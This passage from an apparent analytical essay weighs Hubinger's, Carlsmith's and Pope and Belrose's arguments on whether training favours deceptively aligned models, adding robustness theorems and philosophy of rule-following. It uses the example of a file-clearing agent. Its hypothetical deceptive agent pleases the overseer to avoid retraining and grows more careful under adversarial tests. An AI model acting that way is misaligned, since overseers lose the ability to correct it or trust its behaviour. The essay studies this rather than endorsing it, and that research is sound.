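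He illustrates them with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, about three people who follow the Bible for different reasons but whose conduct would look the same to God. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do what it says, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal would rather be doing mathematics but follows it to the letter because he is afraid of hell.

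On the office drive, an internally aligned agent would contain a full specification of which files to keep, and a corrigibly aligned agent would work this out from what it knows about the manager. A deceptively aligned agent might want as much empty storage as possible, everywhere and forever, and would clear files to the manager's satisfaction until nobody could retrain it. It is trying to pass training, so it matches her verdicts, including the mistaken ones, and deletes the engineer's readings. Her regular mistakes therefore make the intent-modelling policy longer but not the deceptive one.

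To compare the three, Hubinger splits a model's description length into a world model, a procedure for finding actions that achieve a goal, and the goal itself:

$$L=L_{\text{world}}+L_{\text{search}}+L_{\text{goal}}$$

He takes the first two terms to be equal for all three models, so only the lengths of their goals differ. The internally aligned model's goal must specify everything the overseer wants, which might take 50,000 bits. The corrigibly aligned model needs only a pointer, which takes 2,000 bits in the running example. The deceptively aligned model can have whichever long-term goal is shortest, perhaps 100 bits. If the manager's wishes become more complicated, the specification grows and the pointer may grow too, but the deceptive model's goal stays at 100 bits. Hubinger concludes that the deceptive model is the simplest of the three whenever the training objective is complex enough.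 He is much less worried about models trained only to predict text, because prediction is itself a simple goal.

Deception is also the slowest, because before doing anything useful, the agent has to reason that it wants empty drives, that it will get more of them if it survives training, and that the way to survive is to please the manager. A training process that strongly favoured fast computation might therefore avoid it. Hubinger doubts that developers would accept such a process, because he thinks the evidence suggests that a strong preference for fast computation makes models generalise badly. In an experiment that trained translation models of different sizes, the smallest models that fitted the training data did worst on new text.

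That evidence is indirect because the experiment varied the size of the network, which limits both how much computation it can do and how long a policy it can hold. If simplicity means using fewer parameters, as Carlsmith prefers to define it, the same result might be a reason to avoid a strong preference for simplicity. But a small network is different from a small policy inside a large network, so the experiment may not settle either question.

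### What a deceptive policy has to find out

Someone in Hubinger's audience objected that a deceptive model must be more complex because it needs both its own goal and a model of the training process. Hubinger answered that it needs more computation but not a longer description. He argued that any capable model's weights encode how training works, and a deceptive model can use that information on each input to work out what training rewards. The result appears only in its activations, so the weights don't have to contain a separate record of it.

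This answer holds if the ordinary planning procedure can do all the extra reasoning reliably. The agent has to recognise that it is in training, find the facts about the manager that affect her score, and decide whether it is safe to stop cooperating. If general planning often gets one of these steps wrong, the agent loses reward, and training will add parameters to make that step more reliable. Carlsmith suspects that something like this would happen, and that the reasoning a deceptive policy needs could make it longer as well as slower. In the office example, the deceptive agent has a 1,900-bit advantage over the pointer, so the extra parameters would have to add at least that many bits to cancel it.

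The advantage may be much smaller than 1,900 bits. Carlsmith supposes that a model has $2^{50}$ concepts, about $10^{15}$, any of which could serve as a goal. A string of 50 bits is enough to give each concept its own label, so an efficient encoding needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If each bit takes one parameter and the overseer's goal is about average, then pointing at that goal takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing at the goal that needs the fewest. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore save at most one twenty-billionth of its capacity by being deceptive. Carlsmith offers this only as a rough guide and expects the details to be tricky.

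He also questions why pointing to a complicated concept should take more bits than pointing to a simple one, once the world model contains both. He imagines a database in which simple concepts come first. If the overseer's goal is entry 12,634, its address takes 14 bits, while the address of any of the first hundred entries takes at most 7. Deception would then save at least 7 bits. But nobody knows whether networks store concepts in anything like this order.

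Whether such a saving matters depends on how strongly training prefers short policies. If each extra bit halves a policy's chances, a saving of 7 bits makes deception 128 times as likely as following the overseer's goal, and a saving of 50 bits makes it about $10^{15}$ times as likely. If the preference depends instead on the share of the network's capacity that a policy uses, the difference is negligible. Hubinger describes alignment as being some number of bits underwater. He thinks that a deficit of 10 bits would be easy to overcome and that 10,000 might require a fundamental change in how developers train models, but he says it is unclear which figure is closer to the truth.

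Carlsmith's estimate also weakens the case for intent. If it takes about 50 bits to point at any concept, then "what the manager wants", "what the manager will reward" and "empty drives for ever" have descriptions of about the same length, all much shorter than a long list of exceptions. Adversarial training could eliminate the list, but simplicity would barely favour any one of the three as its replacement.

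### If the order of training matters

Lengths decide the outcome only if path dependence is low. Hubinger leans slightly towards thinking it is low, partly because networks that grok end up with exactly the same method. But he also cites an experiment in which some copies of the language model BERT generalised very differently from others after being fine-tuned on the same data.

With high path dependence, which policy training produces depends on how many changes each policy requires and how much each change improves performance. To get an internally aligned model, training would have to perfect the model's proxies before the model understood the training process. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely, because improving a proxy brings diminishing returns while improving the world model still raises performance. A corrigibly aligned model needs a long series of corrections to its pointer.

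In his account, gradient descent reaches deception by a shorter route, keeping whatever proxy the model has and extending that proxy's time horizon. An agent that has come to like emptying the drive in front of it now wants empty drives for ever, and its existing ability to plan leads it to cooperate with training to achieve that goal. If it knows that the manager wouldn't want it to obey a forged message, it will ignore forged messages from then on without being corrected. Once it performs as well as its understanding allows, the content of its goal makes no difference to its reward, so training puts almost no pressure on the goal to change.

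The weak point is the claim that extending the horizon immediately increases reward. An agent that cares about free space for the next few days has no reason to please the manager for months. Even with a longer horizon, it must also understand that training could change its goals, and expect a later opportunity to pursue them. Until it does both, a longer horizon earns no extra reward and may reduce it, if the agent neglects the current drive for later ones. Gradient descent might therefore be no more likely to build half of a deceptive policy than half of a pointer.

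Adversarial training may not remove a deceptive policy once one exists. Testers can stage a situation in which the policy seems to have escaped supervision, and Hubinger expects this to catch some early deceptive policies. But he expects training on these examples to make the policy more careful about when to act on its goal, because giving up the goal would take a much bigger change to the network.

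### The dispute about counting

Hubinger's talk also includes an argument that doesn't depend on the length of any single policy. A model can share the overseer's values exactly in only one way and point at them in several, but an enormous number of long-term goals would make it cooperate with training. If training picks more or less at random among models that perform well, it will probably pick a deceptive one. Carlsmith gives some weight to a looser version, in which the variety of such goals is a reason to take the possibility of a deceptive model seriously.

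Pope and Belrose (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They take the example of a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that give the right answer to all 992 is about

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}\approx 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

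Almost all of these functions get nearly every other problem wrong. Networks trained on this task still learn to add, although counting functions would lead us to expect them to just memorise their examples. Networks that fail outside the training set are not hard to build. Pope and Belrose cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set and obtained ones that were nearly perfect in training and no better than chance elsewhere. Ordinary training avoids such networks, even though many of them lie close to the ones it finds.

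They conclude that we can learn nothing from counting possibilities unless we know how training selects among them, and they put the chance that deception arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The first conclusion is persuasive, but the low figure needs more support, because evidence that training avoids memorising isn't evidence that it avoids deception. In a reply beneath the essay, Carlsmith compares the problem to guessing where Bob ate in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing Bob's tastes, one should give a good deal of weight to a Chinese restaurant. If he played golf last week, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, that shows he doesn't choose at random but reveals little about what he likes to eat. To rule out deception, one would need to know which properties training favours and show that deceptive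 policies lack them.

Hubinger replied that one should count programs rather than functions. If a computer reads an endless random string of zeros and ones as a program, the probability that the string starts with a given sequence of $k$ bits is $2^{-k}$, so a short program that fits the data is more likely than a long one. Memorising 992 sums takes a longer program than adding does, so counting programs correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

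For deception the result is different. Let $a$ be the length of the shortest aligned goal. Let $l$ be the number of bits needed to say that the goal is a long-term one, and $b$ the further bits that specify some particular long-term goal. Hubinger grants for the sake of argument that the aligned goal is shorter than any complete deceptive one, so $a<l+b$. But if almost any continuation of the first $l$ bits produces a goal that would motivate deception, the bits in $b$ don't have to take any particular values, and the probabilities are roughly

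$$P(\text{aligned})\approx 2^{-a},\qquad P(\text{deceptive})\approx 2^{-l}$$

If $a=30$, $l=20$ and $b=15$, the shortest complete deceptive goal is 35 bits long, compared with 30 for the aligned goal. Deception as a whole is still $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times more likely than the aligned goal.

The calculation is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on $l$. The description "In the long term, do what the manager wants" also includes the information that the goal is long-term. Some other long-term goals wouldn't make an agent cooperate with training, perhaps because they are already satisfied or because the agent can't affect them. The more bits it takes to exclude such goals, the larger $l$ becomes, and above 30 bits the conclusion reverses.

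Belrose rejects applying this framework to neural networks. She thinks the analysis should start from the distribution over functions produced by randomly initializing a network's parameters, not from a distribution over computer programs. She adds that giving short programs more weight is a substantive assumption about what is likely. Hubinger replies that this weighting follows from treating each bit as equally likely to be zero or one. But he agrees that applying such theory to real networks is fraught, and says the formalism guards against mistakes in reasoning without showing that its premises are true.

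Pope and Belrose also offer direct evidence that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. A deceptive agent would go against this tendency, they argue, because it would change its behaviour drastically on a subtle sign that nobody was watching. Carlsmith replied that such an agent pursues the same goal throughout, so it isn't clear in what sense it goes against the tendency. But an agent that follows the manager's intent must also react sharply to small details. In the office drive example, a single line about a lawsuit turns a worthless folder into one that the agent must never delete. A tendency towards smooth functions could therefore make training less likely to produce either policy and more likely to produce cruder rules.

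### Whether a network has a goal to point

All these comparisons assume that a network's goal is separate from its abilities, so that training could swap one goal for another and leave the abilities intact. Carlsmith doubts that real networks are divided this cleanly, and Pope and Belrose argue that they aren't. Keeping the goal separate is inefficient, because the network must then retain abilities that might serve any goal and can't specialise in the one it has. Pope and Belrose instead expect a network to have a collection of habits that different situations trigger, and describing these as pursuing a goal may or may not be useful.

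They argue that even an explicit objective inside a system needn't guide the behaviour of the whole system. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system considered vastly more plans, it would find ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. It wouldn't start blackmailing administrators to prevent lawsuits. This is a good reason to doubt that a simple internal objective leads to a far-reaching plot, but it is less reassuring about whether the system does what the hospital wants.

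The same doubt applies to the pointer. If a network has no distinct place for a goal, training can't connect that place to the network's understanding of what the manager wants, and the most likely result is closer to a patchwork. Pope and Belrose are content with this, since they hold that a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to encounter is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice. That standard covers the drives the office agent will probably encounter, but not the rare one that no adversary could build.

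## Whether robustness demands more complexity or less

Christiano asked how much bigger a model must be to behave corrigibly on all inputs while also doing its job. Theorists have studied a similar question about classifiers that face small changes to their inputs. Depending on the task, the added complexity ranges from almost nothing to an exponential increase. Other theorems concern what an agent must know about its surroundings to cope when they change. If the overseer is part of those surroundings, these theorems may show whether a robust agent has to model her.

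### A clue that the adversary can erase

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructs a task with a very simple accurate classifier but no simple robust one. Each input $x$ is a list of $n+1$ numbers. The last $n$ are random bits $z$, each 0 or 1. A fixed function $g$ turns these bits into the label $y$, also 0 or 1, and $g$ is so irregular that no fast program predicts its output noticeably better than guessing. The number at the front of the list gives the label away:

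$$x=(\varepsilon\, g(z),\; z),\qquad y=g(z)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the front number is 0 when the label is 0 and 0.1 when the label is 1, so a classifier that checks whether it exceeds 0.05 is always right. An adversary that can change every number by up to 0.1 can turn a front number of 0 into 0.1 or the reverse, so the classifier can no longer rely on it. The bits can still be recovered by rounding, because a 0 becomes at most 0.1 and a 1 becomes at least 0.9. A classifier that rounds the bits and computes $g$ is therefore robust. But without the front number there is no quicker way to get the label, and the time needed to compute $g$ grows exponentially with $n$.

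A randomly chosen $g$ is irregular enough for the proof. A 30-bit input has about a billion possible values, and most functions on these inputs have no description much shorter than a table with a billion entries. The robust classifier needs that table, while the accurate one makes a single comparison. However, Nakkiran measures complexity by running time, and a slow program can be short. For example, a program that factors numbers by trying each prime in turn takes a few lines, but it could not factor RSA-2048 in any practical amount of time.

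Nakkiran observes that a robust classifier can't rely on the fragile clue and must, in some sense, actually solve the problem. Adversarial training rests on a similar hope, that once the adversary has made a file's age, name and folder useless as clues, the file-clearing agent will have to work out which files to keep. But the problem in Nakkiran's construction is to predict the label, and for the file-clearing agent the label is the office manager's score, including the manager's mistakes.

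Robustness can also require little added complexity. In another of Nakkiran's tasks, the label is 1 or −1, and each number in the input equals the label with probability 51% and its opposite otherwise. With 100,000 numbers, about 51,000 match the label, so the sum is about 2,000 times the label and its sign is almost always correct. An adversary that can change each number by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000 and reverse its sign. Nakkiran proves that weighting the numbers differently doesn't make the sum safe. But rounding each number to 1 or −1 before adding undoes the attack, so one extra step is enough for robustness here.

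### More examples and larger networks

Even where a robust classifier is no more complex, finding it may take more data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, one for each class. The overlap is set so that a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. Against an adversary that can shift every coordinate by a small fixed amount, the number of examples needed grows roughly as $\sqrt d$, so data with 100 times as many dimensions need about ten times as many examples. No learning algorithm or network design can avoid this growth. The proof uses only one shift per class, so the adversary doesn't have to know which classifier it is attacking. As in Nakkiran's case where robustness adds little complexity, the gap disappears in a variant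 where every coordinate is 1 or −1 and the learner may round each perturbed coordinate back to one of those values.

Schmidt and colleagues also describe a real network that needed more data. They trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The trained network resisted attacks on nearly all its training pictures but only 47% of new ones, even though the attacks were of the same kind. Without an attack, it labelled about 87% of new pictures correctly. A network that had learned separate exceptions for each picture would produce this pattern, but the experiment doesn't show that this one had. By analogy, an agent that passed every practice drive, even against a strong adversary, could still fail on other drives of the same sort.

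Network size also affects robustness. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained networks of various sizes on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) reports that accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million. Always guessing the same digit would also score about 10%, so adversarial training failed altogether for the smallest networks.

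Bubeck and Sellke prove a law that may explain why. It concerns a function's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. A small constant means that small attacks have small effects. Suppose a network has $p$ parameters and fits $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. Under fairly broad assumptions about the inputs, and ignoring logarithmic factors, any function $f$ that such a network can represent and that fits the data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow almost certainly satisfies

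$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise level, the variation in labels that the inputs can't explain, and $\epsilon$ is how far the training error falls below it. To keep the left side small, $p$ must be around $nd$, which is $d$ times as many parameters as it would take to fit the examples without requiring smoothness.

The proof is a counting argument. When the dimension $d$ is large, a function that changes slowly has almost the same value nearly everywhere. If the labels are coin flips, a given function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore matches $n$ of them with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ distinguishable functions, so probably none of them fits the labels unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

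Bubeck and Sellke estimate that MNIST images effectively vary along only 15 to 150 dimensions, which implies that a robust network would need about 1 million to 10 million parameters. This overlaps with the range in which the networks became robust, but they call the comparison highly speculative. The same reasoning suggests 10 billion to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, whereas the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion.

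The law depends on noise. If the inputs fully determined the labels, a small network might fit them smoothly and perfectly, and no lower bound on its size would follow. Suppose the manager mis-scores one file in fifty at random. An agent that reproduced all her scores smoothly would need a great many parameters, but the bound wouldn't apply to one that followed her intent and accepted the lost reward. Bubeck and Sellke note that their conclusion doesn't hold if training stops once the error falls to the noise level. This favours modelling intent over memorising verdicts, but only where her mistakes are random, since systematic mistakes aren't noise in this sense.

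Later papers have changed the bound's size and scope. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) drop the main assumption about the inputs and get a weaker bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$. They also show that when the number of examples grows faster than exponentially with the dimension, no network of any size can fit them all smoothly. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension to common classification losses, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers samples that depend on earlier ones, a setting closer to an agent's experience.

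### Easier tasks and smaller networks

Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, appear to find that simpler classifiers are more robust. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with coarser and finer labels. For example, one network might learn only "cat" and "other", the next "cat", "dog" and "other", and so on up to all ten classes. They tested every network in the same way, with an adversary trying to disguise a cat as something else or something else as a cat. After adversarial training, networks with two or four labels did clearly better than those with six or ten. After ordinary training, finer labels helped slightly.

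"Simple" here refers to the number of possible answers. The networks shared one design, so those with two labels had about as many parameters as those with more, but an easier task. Qian and colleagues also combined ten yes-or-no networks into a ten-class classifier. Under one standard attack, it was more accurate than a single ten-class network in every comparison, with 55% against 47% in the most favourable case. But the combination has about ten times as many parameters, so this isn't evidence that shorter policies are more robust. The result is more relevant to what overseers should demand, because telling acceptable actions from unacceptable ones is a coarser task than picking the best action, and may be easier to do robustly for a similar reason.

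### A minimum that applies to every policy

These results set a minimum length for all robust policies, so they don't show which one is shortest. In the invented lengths given earlier for the office drive, the crude rule took 200 bits, a patchwork with twenty clauses took 800, a pointer to the manager's intent took 2,000 and a pointer to her score took 2,300. Suppose a theorem showed that every policy robust to the adversary takes at least 500 bits. That would eliminate the crude rule and leave the others in the same order. A minimum of 1,000 bits would also eliminate the patchwork, by showing that it wasn't robust. Neither minimum would help to choose between the two pointers. A minimum can eliminate a rival to intent modelling only by proving that the rival fails on some input the adversary can reach, and a policy that models the overseer's verdicts perfectly never fails on such an input.

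The results are more relevant to Christiano's question about size. Nakkiran's hard task shows that a robust solution need not be small. But that task relies on a function chosen to be nearly impossible to compute, and Nakkiran thinks such functions are unlikely to occur in nature. People manage to work out what a colleague wants, so the function for inferring intent can't be that hard to compute in ordinary cases.

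The figures themselves, $nd$ and $\sqrt d$, can't be used to estimate how many parameters or practice drives an agent needs. In nearly all this work the adversary makes only small changes that leave the correct answer the same, whereas one added line about a lawsuit can reverse the correct answer for a folder.

### What an agent must know to cope with change

Theorems about what an agent must know come closer to the claim that robust agents model their overseers. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) shows only that some best controller responds to each state of a system in a fixed way. That response could be the same in every state, so the theorem does not prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, though people often cite it as proof.

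Their own theorem concerns causal models, which record how variables affect one another and so predict what happens when somebody changes one. An agent sees some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility, a number that measures success. Somebody may shift the environment by altering variables, for instance by fixing one at a chosen value. A mixture is a random choice among several shifts with set probabilities. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls below the best achievable after the shift. If an agent has zero regret under every shift and mixture, its decisions determine the full causal model of everything that affects its utility. If its regret is small, they determine an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the regret.

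The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent knows which shift has happened. This makes its job easier, so an agent that had to find out for itself would need at least as much knowledge.
- No single policy is best whatever the distribution of the variables. Otherwise the agent could follow that policy in complete ignorance.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. This is true of labelling a picture but usually false of deleting files.
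- Whoever reconstructs the model knows the utility function and which variables exist.
- The environment isn't one of the rare cases in which effects cancel exactly.

### Reading a model from an agent's decisions

The proof uses the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose closing a project affects whether anyone needs its files. Keeping a needed file or deleting an unneeded one earns 1, and the other two outcomes earn 0. We want to find $p$, the probability that somebody needs a file after its project closes, just by watching what a perfect agent decides.

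If we tell the agent that the project has closed, it deletes the file, so $p$ is below one half. We then offer it mixtures. With probability $q$ the project closes, and otherwise we arrange for somebody to need the file for certain. The agent deletes the file when $q=1$ and keeps it when $q=0$. It switches where deleting and keeping are equally good:

$$q(1-p)=qp+(1-q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-\frac{1}{2q}$$

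If the agent switches at $q=0.625$, then $p=1-0.8=0.2$. We repeat the procedure with the project held open. If the probability is now 0.9, the project's status must affect whether people need its files. The full proof works backwards from the utility in this way, identifying the causes of each variable in turn.

This establishes what information the agent's behaviour contains, but not how the agent works. A sufficiently detailed table of what to do after each shift would yield the same causal model, so the theorem excludes a patchwork of rules only if the rules together lack the necessary information. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls the term "world model" misleading because an outsider can reconstruct the model by questioning the agent even if the agent never uses one. The post also calls it unnatural for the agent to learn of each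 shift directly, since real agents have to notice changes with their own senses.

### Later theorems

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment, for example by deleting files.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment. Suppose that for every goal with up to $n$ steps, the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Then its choices reveal the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

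$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With 101 steps and $\delta=0.1$, the error for an event with an even chance is at most about 0.07. For a one-in-a-thousand event, the limit is about 0.005, nearly five times the event's probability. An agent can thus be very competent and still know almost nothing about rare events, such as the unusual sequence of actions that would destroy the legal archive. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model of its environment. In a small simulated environment, they recovered an accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

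*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to agents that see only part of their environment and sometimes act at random. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) shifts the focus from an agent's policy to what the agent must hold in memory.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average and treats each prediction as a bet. Suppose one bet succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%. An agent that picks the worse bet with probability $w$ succeeds with probability $0.8-0.6w$, a proportional shortfall of $0.75w$. If its shortfall is at most 5%, it picks the worse bet less than 7% of the time, so it must be able to tell the two apart. With odds of 51 to 49, even choosing wrongly every time gives a shortfall of only about 4%, so the agent needn't know the difference. Nayebi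 adds that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions that are never tested by its goals. For adversarial training, the theorems therefore require knowledge only of what the adversary can vary. They wouldn't require the file-clearing agent to know how an office changes after ten years of relying on it.

### When the overseer is one of the variables

Whether these theorems require an agent to model the manager depends on what counts as success. If success is the score she gives, the model has to include everything that affects that score, including her opinion of each file and her habit of taking files with meaningless names for junk. An agent that kept earning good scores while an adversary renamed files and changed what she knew would need to have learned that habit. This supports the premise that a robust agent's world model includes much about its overseer.

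Now suppose success means that the files people need survive, which is what the manager wants. Her mistaken opinion of the engineer's readings doesn't affect whether anybody needs them, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to know that opinion. The theorem therefore requires a more detailed model of the overseer from an agent that pursues her score than from one that pursues what she wants.

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any utility that depends on the variables in it, without further data. They suggest that this could explain how training on a narrow objective produces general competence. But the theorem also means that the same model of the manager would be enough for an intent-modelling, a verdict-modelling or a deceptively aligned agent. Because it takes the agent's utility as given, it can't show which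 of these agents will result from training.

The table compares two agents that share a perfect causal model of the office. One keeps the files that people need, and the other seeks the best score.

| What the adversary changes | Agent that follows intent | Agent that seeks the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the manager takes the readings for junk | Keeps them | Deletes them |
| The engineer explains the readings to the manager | Keeps them | Keeps them |
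| Somebody gives the file a clear name | Keeps them | Keeps them |
| The manager knows about the readings but hasn't heard that the engineer has finished with them | Deletes them | Keeps them |

The agents behave differently only where the manager is wrong about the file. If the adversary could stage a wider range of changes, both agents would need a more accurate model of the office, but the manager would still give higher scores to the agent that seeks them.

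## Whether the overseer has a determinate intent on strange inputs

Every comparison so far has assumed that the office manager wants something definite, which a policy can represent well or badly. That is a safe assumption on an ordinary drive, but an adversary looks for unusual drives, and on some of those the manager may want nothing in particular. An intent-modelling policy would then have nothing to model on some of the inputs that are supposed to rule out every shorter policy.

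### Four reasons for an unclear answer

When the manager's guidance about a file is missing or misleading, there are four possibilities:

- She has a view but misstates it. She types "delete everything from May" when she means March.
- She has no view yet, but would form one if she thought about it, and any sensible way of thinking would lead her to the same one.
- She would form a view, but which one depends on how she went about it.
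- She has no view, and no amount of thought would give her one.

An overseer who misstates what she wants still has an intent, and a policy can recover it if it can tell her wishes from her errors. Telling them apart takes assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. In the other cases, there may be no intent for the policy to recover.

The draft that two colleagues disagree about could fall under any of those three, depending on the details. If the draft contains one colleague's medical history, and the other could work just as well from a copy without that history, the manager would probably decide to delete the draft however she came to consider it. If their reasons are about equally strong, she might side with whoever explained first, or she might listen to both for an hour and still have no opinion.

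The last possibility is more likely when the drive's contents are stranger. Suppose a folder holds the letters of a colleague who has died, and only a program that answers messages in the colleague's style still opens them. The program reads the letters every night, but nobody has written to it for a year. The manager wants to keep whatever somebody still needs. She has never had to decide whether a program counts as somebody when clearing a drive, and perhaps nothing she cares about settles the question.

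A definition makes the distinctions sharper. Let $D$ be the set of ways of reflecting that the manager would accept as fair, and let $v(x,d)$ be the view she would reach about input $x$ by way of $d$. Her intent is then

$$I(x)=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } v(x,d)=a \text{ for every } d\in D\\ \text{undefined} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Some philosophers treat vague words similarly, counting a sentence as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. A weakness of the definition is that people can disagree about which ways of reflecting are fair, and so about what belongs in $D$. A larger $D$ leaves more inputs without an answer.

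### Whether past instructions settle new cases

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and is now asked for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

$$x\oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

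Her past answers fit both functions, and if she meant quus, she should now answer 5. Kripke argues that nothing else about her rules out that she meant quus. She may have told herself to count out two heaps and then count them together, but she has only ever counted small heaps, and the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Her dispositions can't determine what she ought to answer either, because they are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes.

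Kripke's sceptical argument about meaning gives no special reason to worry about strange inputs, because it applies equally to every new input. An agent that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 before wiping the drive behaves like someone who means quus rather than plus. If the sceptic is right, nothing about the manager makes wiping the drive contrary to what she meant, and the same is true of any mistake the agent makes with next Tuesday's lunch menu.

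The answer Kripke finds in Wittgenstein does separate strange inputs from ordinary ones. On this view, we say that somebody means addition when her answers agree with those the rest of us would give, and no deeper fact is required. People agree about lunch menus, but they have no established practice for the letters that only a program reads, so the manager's earlier instructions would have meant nothing about those letters.

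David Lewis gave a leading reply to the sceptic in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He held that some properties and functions are more natural than others, and that, other things being equal, our words and intentions are about the natural ones. Addition is more natural than quus, which follows a different rule when the numbers get large. Kripke had already rejected an appeal to simplicity, because simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact. Lewis avoids this objection because he treats naturalness as part of what makes it true that she meant addition, not as evidence that she did.

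This reply supports the argument for modelling intent because it explains why wiping the drive would go against the manager's instructions. It also resembles Wentworth's hope that human values are a natural abstraction. However, it only helps where one way of extending the instructions to new cases is clearly more natural than the rest. "Keep a file if any colleague needs it" and "delete a file if any colleague has good reason to want it gone" seem equally natural, and both apply to the disputed draft.

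Friedrich Waismann's "Verifiability" (1945) raises a less sweeping doubt by introducing the idea of open texture. Waismann imagined an animal that looks like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or that revives in circumstances where a cat would stay dead. Our rules for using the word "cat" don't settle whether this animal is one. He distinguished this from ordinary vagueness, which we can reduce by making a rule more exact. Open texture remains however exact we make the rules, because unforeseen circumstances can always arise. The manager could specify that programs don't count as "somebody". She might then meet a colleague who has lost her voice and speaks through a program that depends on old recordings, and have to decide whether the colleague or the program needs them. An adversary that can construct any situation is very good at finding cases that the rules don't settle.

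The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules. In 1958, and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961), he used the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought the difficulty lay partly in the aim behind the rule. Whoever made it wanted a peaceful park but had never considered electric toy cars, so had not decided how much peace to give up for the children who enjoy them. When the case comes up, somebody has to choose, and the choice makes the aim more definite. A perfect model of the rule-maker wouldn't reveal that choice beforehand.

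Lon Fuller replied to Hart in 1958 with the example of a group that wants to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that we need to know a rule's purpose even where its words seem plain. This favours a policy that models intent over a patchwork that applies the words of past instructions. Hart's toy car shows that a rule's purpose can also fail to settle a case, though presumably less often than its words do.

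### How the manager makes up her mind

Christiano conceded much of this in 2018, when another participant asked whether an AI system could be aligned with a government, or with someone who constantly acts against her own better judgement. He replied that one can't describe a person very precisely as having values. To get values from her, one must add some process of deliberation and make an assumption about where it ends up. He said that different processes give different values, and that he expected to reach somewhat different values by writing than by talking to himself. He added that his own definition of alignment had hidden this complication in the word "wants".

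He expected this dependence to be greatest at the start and to shrink towards zero as deliberation continued. He doubted it would matter much in the end, but allowed that it could. He thought groups probably depend more on the process than individuals do, which is relevant because the overseer of a real system is usually a company.

A simple model shows what fading would achieve. Let $b$, between −1 and 1, be the balance of reasons for keeping a file, and suppose that whoever speaks to the manager first pushes her by 1 in one direction or the other. If each round of reflection halves that push, then after $n$ rounds her leaning is

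$$b\pm 2^{-n}$$

After $n$ rounds, the first speaker still determines the outcome only if $b$ lies within $2^{-n}$ of zero. If all values of $b$ are equally common, this is true of about one drive in a thousand after ten rounds. But an adversary that can search a billion drives can find about a million such drives. So even when the outcome rarely depends on who speaks first, the adversary can still find many inputs on which the answer is arbitrary.

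In this model those inputs are close calls, and a wrong answer to a close call does little harm by the manager's own standards. The danger is greater if reflection sometimes strengthens the first push, as when someone hears one side of a quarrel and interprets everything afterwards to fit it. The manager could then end up firmly convinced either way. Christiano gave no evidence that this is rare, and strange inputs seem a likely place for it because people have had little practice with them.

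### Pictures that stop matching their labels

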